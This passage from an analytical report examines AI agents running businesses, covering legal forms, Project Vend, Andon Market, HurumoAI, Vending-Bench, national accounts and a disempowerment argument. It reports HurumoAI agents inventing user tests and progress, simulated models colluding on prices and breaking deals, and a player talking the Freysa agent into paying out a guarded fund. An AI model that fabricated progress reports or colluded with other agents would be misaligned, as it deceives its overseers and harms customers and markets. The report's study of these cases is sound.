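
An agent could avoid responsibility by acting without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues therefore do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough and discuss making A-corps compulsory. That would be a much bigger change than Delaware's trial, because banks, suppliers and websites would have to refuse agents without certificates.

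The table compares who would control each type of company.

| | Ordinary LLC run by an agent | LLC without members | Delaware AIC | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | The owner | The founder, before leaving | The member, through the statement of purpose | The human owners at first, though the AI managers may develop their own goals |
| Selects each transaction | The AI agent | The AI system | The AI agent | The AI managers and the agents they authorise |
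| Approves it | Nobody, unless the owner asks to | Nobody | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely |
| Can stop or reverse it | The owner can remove the agent | Perhaps only a court or a state official | The member or the Secretary of State can stop the company | The owners, if they keep the power to withdraw the certificate |
| Receives the proceeds | The owner | Nobody; the company keeps them | The member | The A-corp, and through it the human owners |

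Completed sales would usually stand in all four cases.

### Laws against AI personhood

Other states have passed or considered laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho's 2022 law also covers animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from recognising AI systems, bodies of water, plants and several other things as legal persons. A Kentucky measure denies AI systems personhood.

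These laws would have little effect on most of the arrangements described here. In an AI-run LLC, the company is the legal person and the software has no rights of its own. Utah can therefore deny personhood to AI systems while letting DAOs register as companies. Even Delaware's AIC does not make its manager a legal person that could own property.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers, and would assign responsibility for harm to people such as owners and developers. The bill would block an Ohio version of the AIC, but would be harder to apply to an owner who holds the title of manager and accepts whatever an agent proposes. US courts also usually decide questions about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed, so Ohio might still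 have to deal with companies that Delaware had allowed an AI agent to manage.

### Manfred, ClawBank and Meow

In 2026, promoters began to claim that AI agents had formed companies and opened bank accounts. One claim was about Manfred, an agent associated with the startup ClawBank, and another was about Meow, a financial technology company that offers business accounts. An agent may well be able to complete the forms, but US rules still require a human at several points.

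| Step | What an AI agent can do | Where a person is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Form an LLC | Prepare and submit the documents | A person, or a company that people own, becomes the member |
| Get a federal tax number | Fill in the application | The application must name a human "responsible party" who controls the company |
| Open a bank account | Supply documents and answer questions | The bank must identify a human who controls the company, and every human who owns 25% or more |
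| Make payments | Choose and start them | The account holder gives the agent access |

If Manfred's company has a US tax number and bank account, at least one person must therefore have supplied an identity for it. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, and Manfred cannot fill that role. The same applies to any business account that an agent opens through Meow. Saying that "an AI agent formed a company" is misleading about who owns it, even when an agent did complete the paperwork.

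A person could lend her name to a company's paperwork, give the agent the passwords and never look at the company's bank account again. The agent would then have effective control, though the bank's file would still list her as the person in charge. To find out how independent such an agent is, an investigator would need to know who supplied the starting capital, who can change the agent's access and who has withdrawn any profit.

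### What registers could count

Existing registers would mostly not show which companies AI agents run. A Delaware LLC does not have to name its members or managers when it forms. Britain publishes the names of company directors and now checks their identities, but every British company must have at least one human director. In both registers, a company that an AI agent runs from day to day therefore looks like any other.

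Records of beneficial owners show who owns or controls a company in law, but not who chooses its transactions. US coverage is also poor, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government. Banks still collect this information when a company opens an account, but they keep it confidential. Their forms also require companies to name a human as the person in control, so even a complete set of bank records would list no AI managers.

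Tax records could offer indirect evidence that AI agents run some companies. If one person is the responsible party for 500 active companies with no employees, she is probably not making all their decisions. But she might be a property investor with a separate LLC for each building, or a professional who sets up companies for clients. Tax officials could use this pattern to choose companies for a survey, but should not count all of them as AI-run.

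A better method would be to ask each company to state in its annual filing whether software chooses most of its purchases and sales without a person's approval, and roughly what share of its spending is chosen this way. Some owners would answer carelessly or lie, so the registrar would need to check a sample of answers against bank records and the agents' logs.

Delaware's AICs would be easy to count, because each one's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase, and its certificate must state that an AI agent manages it. The capital rule would also allow a lower estimate of the money they hold. If the state set the minimum at $100,000, 200 properly funded AICs would hold at least $20 million in cash or similar assets. But an owner who wanted to avoid scrutiny could let an agent run an ordinary LLC, which would not be counted.

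## How AI-run businesses have performed

People have let AI agents run vending machines, a shop, a café and a software start-up, mostly as experiments. Anthropic's office vending machines eventually sold goods at a profit. The shop and the café have struggled to cover even the cost of running their AI models. People supplied money or labour in every trial.

### What it takes to break even

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without continuing human participation. It pays its own way over a given period if

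E[*R*] ≥ *C*_inf + *C*_tool + *C*_cloud + *C*_tx + *C*_retry.

E[*R*] is expected revenue. The costs are inference (running the model), outside tools, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts that the agent has to repeat.

Model providers charge by the token, meaning a fragment of text, not a payment token. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Suppose an agent running a gift shop reads 5 million tokens a day and writes 200,000. Inference then costs $48 a day. If tools cost $3, servers $2 and repeated work $6, the daily total is $59 before transaction fees. On a $20 sale, a card fee of 30 cents plus 2.9% comes to 88 cents.

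The condition leaves out stock, rent and wages, so it suits an agent that sells digital work better than one that runs a shop. The table adds these costs, using assumed figures of $12 for each item and $25 an hour for one clerk at a time, 56 hours a week. The rent is $7,500 a month, which is what Andon Market in San Francisco pays according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

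| Costs counted | Daily cost before any sale | Left from each $20 sale | Sales needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and card fees only | $59 | $19.12 | 4 |
| Stock as well | $59 | $7.12 | 9 |
| Stock, rent and wages | $509 | $7.12 | 72 |

If the model cost a tenth as much, the shop would still need 65 sales a day. Cheaper models would help an agent that sells research reports far more than one that sells candles.

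### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

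Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had better tools. For example, it could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared. Revenue was still small, with one message during a quarter reporting $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000.

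That message came from Seymour Cash, a second AI agent that Anthropic had installed as chief executive to impose discipline. Cash miscalculated the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this partly to Cash and Claudius running on the same model. Anthropic had more success with a checklist that prompted Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which made its quotes higher and more realistic.

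People remained closely involved. Anthropic did not give Claudius access to a payment interface, so that it would always check with a human before buying. Staff stocked the shelves and stepped in when the agents made mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge.

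Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. Futurism reported that the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The reporters were trying to break the system, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform in ordinary trading, but a shop open to the public will have some customers who do the same.

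The second phase is the best result so far for a physical business run by an AI agent. But Anthropic's account doesn't include the cost of running the agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the business met Qu and colleagues' condition. Most of its customers worked for the company running the experiment.

### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

Andon Labs then opened a real shop, Andon Market. The company's founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, the Claude-based agent that manages the shop, a corporate card, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna's prediction was wrong, and by September the balance had fallen to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, according to the news site SFGate, quoted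 in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The $40,000 fall probably understates the loss. Five months' rent would be $37,500, which would leave only $2,500 of the fall to cover stock, tokens and wages for the two full-time workers Luna hired. Sales were too low to cover the rest, so Andon Labs has probably paid some bills from another account. The whole lease would cost $270,000, nearly three times Luna's budget, and only the people and the company behind Luna can be held to it.

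Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, describes the agent ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and changing staff schedules without prior human approval. SFGate's reporter wrote that people had to rubber-stamp every decision. Felix Carson, a clerk, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room to avoid leaving the sales floor. But customers cannot simply pay him. SFGate's reporter had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, and Luna misheard the brand name "Olipop" as "lollipop".

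In August, Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market in San Francisco, recommended firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). People reviewed the recommendation and carried out the firing, though headlines called it the first by an AI boss (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Luna owns nothing, and the staff legally work for Andon Labs (Fortune, 2026), although Andon Market's website calls the shop the city's "first AI-owned boutique" and signs a motto "Luna, Owner".

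Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, has similar trouble. It makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and Mona's token costs match or exceed revenue on many days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On days when token costs exceed revenue, the café fails even the weakest test in the table above.

None of this proves that a person would have done better. New shops often lose money, and nobody gave a human manager the same premises, budget and goal for comparison. The founders also said they were not trying to build a chain of AI-run shops.

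### HurumoAI

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in 2025 and staffed it almost entirely with AI agents, including a chief executive, a head of technology and a head of marketing. He described the experience in Wired and in his podcast *Shell Game*. The company's product, Sloth Surf, wastes time online on a user's behalf and sends back a summary.

The agents often invented progress. The agent serving as head of technology reported user tests that had never happened, and these reports were saved in its memory, so it treated them as fact in later conversations. The agents also had trouble stopping. After Ratliff joked about a company outing, they kept exchanging messages to plan it until they had used up $30 of prepaid credit. Still, they helped produce a working prototype within about three months, with Ratliff setting the tasks and a Stanford student writing software to keep the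 meetings short. HurumoAI is useful evidence about how agents work together, but Ratliff's story does not include the financial accounts needed to judge whether the company could cover its costs.

### A simulated vending business

Simulated businesses have done much better than the real shops. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. It has to order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries can fail and customers can demand refunds. These were the top five scores on 23 September 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2.

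| Model | Average final balance | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead looks real, but the gap between the two Claude models is far too small to show which is better. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best model made about a quarter of that.

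Andon Labs also ran a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 operated competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. The article reports that Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182, but this is also its score in the solo test, so the article may have mixed up the two results.

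The simulation leaves out much of what has gone wrong at Andon Market. Its vending machine has no clerks to manage, and its customers buy according to a formula. Luna had to work out what passers-by in one San Francisco neighbourhood would want, and filled the shop with board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. A high score is good evidence that a model can keep orders and prices consistent for a year, but much weaker evidence that it can find a business worth running.

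### AI systems said to hold wealth

Some AI systems have become known for their wealth without running a business. The most famous is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, set up on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by the chatbot's posts, and people sent some to a wallet associated with the chatbot. The wallet held about 1.9 million GOAT, which was worth more than $1 million once the price passed 53 cents, and news outlets called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

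Ayrey controlled the wallet, so Truth Terminal could ask for money and promote the coin but could not send a payment without him. He later set up a foundation to look after its assets. The wallet's value came from a gift and from speculation in a coin that later lost most of its price, so almost none of it was revenue in Qu and colleagues' sense. The chatbot's posts clearly helped to raise the coin's price, which is a form of economic influence but not control of the money.

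Freysa, a game launched in November 2024, came closer to giving an AI system control of money. Its designers told an AI agent never to release a prize fund and charged players for each attempt to get it to do so. On the 482nd attempt, a player convinced the agent that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, and the agent paid out about $47,000. The agent's output decided the transfer, but the player had effectively chosen it.

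### Work that people still do

Reports that an AI agent "runs" a business tend to leave out much of the human work:

- People sign the contracts. Andon Labs' founders took on the shop's lease, and their company is the legal employer.
- People prove who they are. Luna uses Stripe for payments, Square for the checkout and Gusto for staff records, Sherwood News reports, and payment companies, like banks, have to identify the people behind a business.
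- People move things. At the seven office vending machines described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents could pay Andon Labs a fee to help with ordering and restocking. This at least puts the labour in the accounts, if the fee covers its full cost.
- People correct mistakes. Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). Andon Labs also maintains the computers and databases that Luna depends on.

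The control questions have these answers for two of the businesses and for Truth Terminal's wallet.

| | Project Vend, second phase | Andon Market | Truth Terminal's wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Ayrey, for spending |
| Selects each transaction | The agents | Luna, for stock and prices | Donors chose what to send; Ayrey chose what to spend |
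| Approves it | A person, for purchases; the AI chief executive, for discounts | Nobody for routine orders, by Luna's account; people, by SFGate's | Ayrey |
| Can stop or reverse it | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs can switch Luna off but would still owe the rent | Ayrey could stop spending; completed transfers are final |
| Receives the proceeds | The companies behind the project | Andon Labs, if there is ever a profit | Ayrey at first, then the foundation |

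### What to record for each business

A tracker of AI-run businesses should start with revenue from customers other than the sponsor, its staff and its investors. It should also separate repeat customers from one-time visitors, since many people, including reporters, go to Andon Market because an AI agent runs it.

The tracker should then record the surplus after computing costs and every bill the sponsor pays. Suppose a shop takes $4,000 in a month, $1,000 of it from its sponsor's employees. Excluding their purchases leaves $3,000 of sales, which required $1,800 of stock and $100 in card fees, and the agent cost $900 to run. The shop appears to have a surplus of $200, but if the sponsor also paid a clerk $2,000, the shop lost $1,800.

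The tracker should separately count at least two kinds of human intervention: decisions that a person approved beforehand and mistakes that a person corrected afterwards. Routine physical work is easier to compare in hours. The tracker should also record how many decisions someone reviewed, since fewer interventions may only mean that people checked less.

The tracker should name everyone who may withdraw money and record whether the agent can pay itself, its suppliers or a new wallet without their approval. A business could earn a steady surplus without human intervention and still be an ordinary investment for the person who collects the profit each month.

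Andon Labs could soon supply many more cases. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to agents with access to email, banking and a telephone. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list, so Andon Labs could require these records from anyone who joins.

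## AI-controlled activity in national accounts and financial statistics

National accounts are the tables statisticians use to calculate GDP. They record what households, companies and governments produce, buy, own and owe, but not who or what made each decision. If an AI agent chooses a pair of shoes for a shopper, the accounts look the same as if she had chosen that pair herself.

### Why an AI system is not an institutional unit

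Countries compile their accounts under the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international rulebook that the United Nations publishes with the International Monetary Fund and other bodies. The accounts consist of entries for institutional units, which can own assets, take on debts, sign contracts and make economic decisions for which they are legally responsible. According to a United Nations draft of the 2025 revision, a unit must also have a complete set of accounts, or statisticians must be able to compile a meaningful set for it.

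Companies, non-profit institutions and government bodies can all be units. Statisticians normally treat a household, rather than each person in it, as a unit because it may be impossible to draw up a separate balance sheet for each member, according to another United Nations draft. They group the units into five sectors: non-financial corporations, financial corporations, government, households, and non-profit institutions serving households.

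An AI agent fails most of these tests. Someone could compile accounts for the office shop that Anthropic's agent Claudius ran, but the money and the debts belonged to the companies behind the project. The SNA treats the software as an asset of its owner. An AI system could become a unit if a country made it a legal person that could hold property. But under Delaware's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Company, the company would be the unit and the agent would only manage it.

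European Union rules for national accounts exclude, in principle, transactions between parts of the same unit. If a firm's purchasing agent pays its research agent for a report, the accounts therefore do not record the payment. Payments that wallet owners made to themselves, which inflated x402 figures, would also be excluded if statisticians knew that the payer and recipient were the same.

### Legal and economic ownership

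The SNA distinguishes an asset's legal owner from its economic owner. Draft chapters in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025) define the legal owner as the unit entitled by law to claim the asset's benefits. The economic owner is the unit that can claim the benefits of using the asset because it accepts the risks.

An asset's legal owner and economic owner are usually the same unit, but a finance lease separates them. Suppose a bank holds the title to a delivery van, and a bakery leases the van for its whole working life and bears the cost if it breaks down. The bakery records the van on its balance sheet, and the bank records a loan. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft chapter on digitalisation, applies the same reasoning to computing. A customer with a long-term contract for its own server in a data centre is the server's economic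 owner if the customer bears the operating risk. A firm that rents computing by the hour to run an AI agent is buying a service.

Economic ownership depends on who bears the risk, not on who decides, so a fund remains the economic owner of its shares even if a model picks every one of them. The SNA has a separate test of control, which statisticians use to classify companies as public or private, and as domestic or foreign-controlled. The controller is whoever can determine the company's general policy, usually by holding most of the votes, which is close to the test Means used in 1931. Only an institutional unit or a group of units can be the controller under the SNA.

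### AI, data and crypto in the 2025 revision

The 2025 SNA updates the 2008 rules to cover developments such as globalisation and digitalisation, according to the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). It groups AI with software, as a produced asset. If a developer spends $100 million building a model that it will use for several years, the spending counts as investment and, except for the part spent on imports, adds to GDP.

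How a customer's purchase is recorded depends on the contract. A software licence that lasts more than a year is normally an asset of the customer, while a shorter one is a service. During consultation, someone pointed out that the draft did not mention AI services. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* includes a proposal to add "artificial intelligence computing services" to the paragraph on cloud computing.

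The new rules also count data as an asset if using them in production brings an economic benefit. Most firms collect their own data, so statisticians value the data at the cost of production.

National accounts classify a crypto asset by whether anyone owes the holder something. A stablecoin that its issuer must redeem for dollars is a financial asset for the holder and a liability for the issuer. Bitcoin has no issuer, and Finance Middle East reports that such tokens are now "non-produced nonfinancial assets", which count towards national wealth. On this reading, the GOAT tokens in Truth Terminal's wallet were an asset of Andy Ayrey's household and, if he transferred them, later of his foundation.

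The revision also defines AI and recommends that countries develop indicators for AI, cloud computing and e-commerce, according to an article by IMF staff that EACCNY republished. These indicators will provide more information on how much AI countries make and use, but not on what AI agents decide. For example, the draft chapter defines e-commerce by whether the order went through a computer network designed for ordering, so an agent's order qualifies just as a person's does.

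### Three transactions in the accounts

The table traces two purchases and a profit, leaving taxes aside.

| What happens | Sector | Main entry | Matching entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household's agent buys shoes for €95 | Households | Final consumption of €95 | The household's bank deposits fall by €95, or its card debt rises |
| A firm's agent buys a data request for one cent | Non-financial corporations | Intermediate consumption of one cent | The seller's output rises by one cent |
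| An AI-managed company keeps a $40,000 profit | Non-financial corporations | Operating surplus of $40,000, which becomes saving | The company's bank deposits rise by $40,000 |

The shop's output is its margin on the shoes, which is €35 if it paid a wholesaler €60. The rest of the price is the output of businesses earlier in the supply chain. The shopper may also pay €20 a month for her agent. National accounts record this as household spending on a service, whether the agent buys her shoes or only helps with her letters.

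When a firm's AI agent pays one cent to request a data record, the firm is buying a service under the 2025 national accounting rules, because it gets limited access to the record rather than general rights to a copy. The purchase is intermediate consumption, meaning a good or service that a business uses up in making something else. The cent adds to the seller's value added and reduces the buyer's, so GDP rises only if the request makes the buyer's final product worth more. If the agent pays in a stablecoin, a financial asset also passes from buyer to seller. In practice, statisticians would see only the firm's yearly spending on data.

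Suppose an AI-managed company takes in $100,000, spends $60,000 on supplies and computing, and employs nobody. Its value added is $40,000, all of it operating surplus, the income left after paying for supplies and labour. A company with a human manager, no staff, and the same revenue and spending would have identical entries.

In the United States, the profit might not be counted as company profit. When an LLC has one human owner, she usually reports its income on her own tax return, so the national accounts would normally include the $40,000 in personal income, as if she had run the business herself.

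National accounts would record Bayern's company without members slightly differently from a company with owners. The SNA treats shares as a company's liability to its owners. A company without owners has no such liability, so its accumulated profit would be recorded as its own net worth. But charitable foundations also have no owners, so statisticians could not tell from this entry that an AI system was in charge.

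### What would an AI share of GDP measure?

National accounts do not report the AI share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. They divide GDP by income into wages, the surplus and mixed income of businesses, and taxes on production less subsidies. An AI system receives none of these, so its contribution ends up mainly in profits, wages or lower prices. Statisticians would have to choose among several ways to measure an AI share, and the results can differ enormously.

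Consider an economy with a GDP of $1 billion. A shop lets an AI agent choose its stock, suppliers and prices.

| Business | Sales | Purchases from the other businesses | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | $30 million, to the AI developer | None | $30 million |
| AI developer | $50 million, to the shop | $30 million | $20 million |
| Shoe factory | $250 million, to the shop | None | $250 million |
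| Shop | $400 million, to households | $300 million | $100 million |
| Everyone else | $600 million, to households | None | $600 million |

The data centre and the developer together pay $20 million in wages, which leaves $30 million as the return on their chips, buildings and models. The next table compares five possible AI shares. Its last column covers the case where the prices of AI services and computing halve while everything else, including wages and the shop's prices, stays the same.

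| Measure | Amount | Share of GDP | Share after AI prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of AI firms | $80 million | 8% | 4% |
| Value added of AI firms | $50 million | 5% | 2.5% |
| Value added by AI capital | $30 million | 3% | 0.5% |
| Value added of the shop the agent runs | $100 million | 10% | 12.5% |
| Sales of the shop the agent runs | $400 million | 40% | 40% |

The agent runs the same shop before and after the price cut, but the first three measures fall by half or more. Falling AI prices could therefore make the AI economy appear to shrink even while more businesses hand their decisions over to AI.

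Adding up revenue counts the data centre's $30 million twice, once when the developer pays it and again as part of the price the developer charges. The shop's sales likewise include $250 million of the factory's work. If an AI agent took over the factory too, AI-directed sales would reach $650 million, or 65% of GDP, although households still bought only $400 million of shoes. In real economies, total business sales are far larger than GDP, so AI-directed sales could eventually exceed 100% of GDP.

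Value added under AI direction avoids this duplication and is the closest of the five to a measure of control. It should not be called "AI share of GDP", because the shop's $100 million includes the work of its human staff. Measuring it also requires a rule for deciding when an agent directs a business.

Isolating the contribution of AI capital takes more assumptions. Economists estimate what it costs to use an asset for a year:

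*u* = *p*(*r* + δ − π),

where *p* is its price, *r* the return that investors require, δ the share of its value lost to ageing, and π the yearly change in the price of new ones. For a $30,000 chip with *r* at 8%, δ at 22% and π at −10%, the annual cost is $12,000. If the chip ages more slowly and δ is 12%, the cost falls to $9,000. Nobody yet knows well how fast AI chips age, and trained models are even harder to value.

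Published figures for AI's economic weight use several of these approaches. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that companies that make AI models account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, a measure of revenue. Some economists treat AI as a separate economy that trades with the human one. A preliminary estimate on that basis was about $250 billion for the United States in 2025, or a little under 1% of GDP.

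Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Imports held the contribution down because GDP subtracts them. If a US company buys $100 million of foreign servers, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP on net. None of these figures includes the value of what AI agents choose to buy.

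### What other records contain

Statisticians have other sources besides the national accounts, but most contain little about who started a transaction.

| Source | What it measures | Who started the transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Central-bank payment statistics | Number and value of payments, by method | Some detail, such as whether a payment service acted for the customer, but no category for AI agents |
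| Financial accounts | What each sector owns and owes | Nothing |
| Legal entity identifiers | The identity and parent companies of firms and funds | Nothing; the records do not name managers |
| Company filings | Sales, costs, investment and assets | Normally nothing |
| Business surveys | Whether a firm uses AI, and sometimes for what | Nothing about individual transactions |

European trading reports are the main exception, since they already distinguish people's investment decisions from those of algorithms.

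Business surveys come closest to measuring AI-controlled activity, but their results depend heavily on the question. TechInformed, covering a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that just over 21% of US businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports 69% from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The first figure comes from a Census Bureau survey in which most firms are very small. Willison's chart of the October data, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), shows that 40.7% of US firms with at least 250 employees used AI.

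In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use from producing goods or services to any business function. The new series starts well above the old one, partly because of the change in wording, so joining the two would overstate the growth in AI use. Neither version distinguishes a firm whose clerk tidies emails with a chatbot from one whose AI agent places every order.

### What statistical agencies are building

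Most official work in 2025 and 2026 has concerned the production of AI. The US national accounts have no line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) had to estimate its effects indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains how to measure AI separately in a satellite account, a supplementary set of tables that covers one part of the economy using the same methods as GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) already publishes a satellite account for the digital economy, which made up 10% of US GDP in 2022.

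To measure AI production, statisticians would first choose the relevant products from the national tables, such as chips, software, computing services and research. They would then estimate how much of each is AI, and trace that production to industries, jobs and wages. The second step is the hardest because the US tables have no category that contains only AI, although they are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. New government surveys could fill this gap but would take many years. Highfill and colleagues suggest using commercial data or the financial reports of companies such as Nvidia.

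Vipin Arora, director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), announced in June that the bureau would publish experimental figures on the size of the American AI economy within the year, covering data centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities (Arora, 2026). BEA now lists these statistics as released. It calls their subject the "SI economy" because a September executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The Federal Reserve (2026) has proposed indicators for judging whether AI's effects are spreading from investment to jobs and productivity.

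Brookings, a research institute, published a proposal for a Generative AI Intensity Index, which would combine surveys with usage data from AI providers to measure use by sector and region. Providers' logs could in principle show which agents place orders, but they contain customers' trade secrets, so providers would have to report only totals.

### Recording who chose

A satellite account would help track the AI industry, but it would not show what AI systems control, as the shop example illustrates. Its figures could also reveal confidential information. If three developers sell $100 billion of AI services in total and the largest sells $60 billion, the largest can subtract its own sales from the published total and learn that its two rivals together sell $40 billion. Statistical agencies normally withhold such figures, which could leave gaps in the industries of most interest.

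Adding a survey question would be the cheapest way to learn about control by AI systems. The Census Bureau sends its business survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks, so a question there about purchases that no person approved would bring answers sooner than one in companies' annual filings. Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* lists two other US surveys that carry AI questions. One, the Management and Organizational Practices Survey, has asked factories whether plant managers or head office decide matters such as prices and hiring, and it could add software as a possible answer. Small firms would resent another question, but even rough answers would give a baseline.

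Payment records could provide more exact figures if each payment carried a field with three values: a person confirmed it, an agent chose it within a mandate, or unknown. Adding the field to bank transfers would mean changing software at thousands of banks and payment companies. Users might avoid the agent label if banks declined payments carrying it more often, so a central bank would need to publish the "unknown" total beside the others.

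The field would show a bank which customers let software spend their money, and fraudsters and advertisers would also want this information. Central banks do not need individual records for their statistics, so they could collect monthly totals by type of purchase and leave out categories with few customers.

Statistical agencies could mark AI-managed companies in the confidential business registers from which they draw their survey samples. They could then compare these companies' sales, profits and survival with those of similar companies. Owners would have to report when an agent took over most decisions and when a person took them back, and many would forget. A public marker, for example in the legal entity identifier, would be more useful to suppliers and lenders, but it would also help anyone who wanted to trick purchasing agents find companies that use them.

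The 2025 SNA does not require any of these additions. Countries already face high costs for the revision itself, and a United Nations implementation strategy calls on them to find the funding. A survey question could be added without waiting for that work.

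## Does growing AI economic agency signal disempowerment?

A rise in spending directed by AI agents could mean that people are delegating tasks to software that still works for them, or that they are losing influence over the economy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Total spending could rise in either case, so telling them apart requires evidence that would differ between the two.

### How competition could erode influence

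The economic argument has five steps.

1. Competition rewards delegation. A firm whose managers review every order is slower and more expensive than a rival whose AI agent places them, so it has to copy the rival or lose customers.
2. AI is easier to expand than human skill. A firm with enough computing power can run another copy of a trained model at once, whereas a new buyer takes years to train. People who expect this may invest less in training, which widens the gap.
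3. Human labour and judgment matter less to production. Workers earn a smaller share of income and lose the leverage that comes from being able to quit or refuse.
4. Markets respond less to human wants, because people account for a smaller share of the money that companies compete for.
5. Owners keep their titles but lose influence, because AI systems make the decisions and owners can no longer follow them well enough to intervene.

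Growing AI economic agency could disempower people without any AI system disobeying anyone, and owners may profit at every step. High profits and satisfied owners are therefore poor evidence against the disempowerment argument, because we would expect both in the early years if it were correct.

Economic theory offers some support for the claim about labour. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but wages settle at the value of what the computing needed to replace a worker could produce elsewhere. If that value is $50,000 a year per worker, ten million workers earn $500 billion in total. As the economy grows from $1 trillion to $50 trillion, their share of it falls from 50% to 1%, even though their pay stays the same.

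In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit criticises economists who build models of this kind for changing a few parameters and assuming that society's basic structure survives. The wage in Restrepo's model, for instance, is useful to a worker only if the law still protects her earnings.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people direct a shrinking share of the economy, though they may be richer than before. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably get what they need.

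Disempowerment can be relative or absolute, and either can happen while the economy grows. Suppose an economy grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while the part that people direct grows from $90 billion to $300 billion. People direct more than three times as much as before, but they are disempowered in relative terms because their share has fallen from 90% to 30%. They are disempowered in absolute terms if they can no longer afford what they need. For example, a household's income might double from $40,000 to $80,000 while AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity, so that the food, housing and energy it used to buy for $30,000 now cost $90,000.

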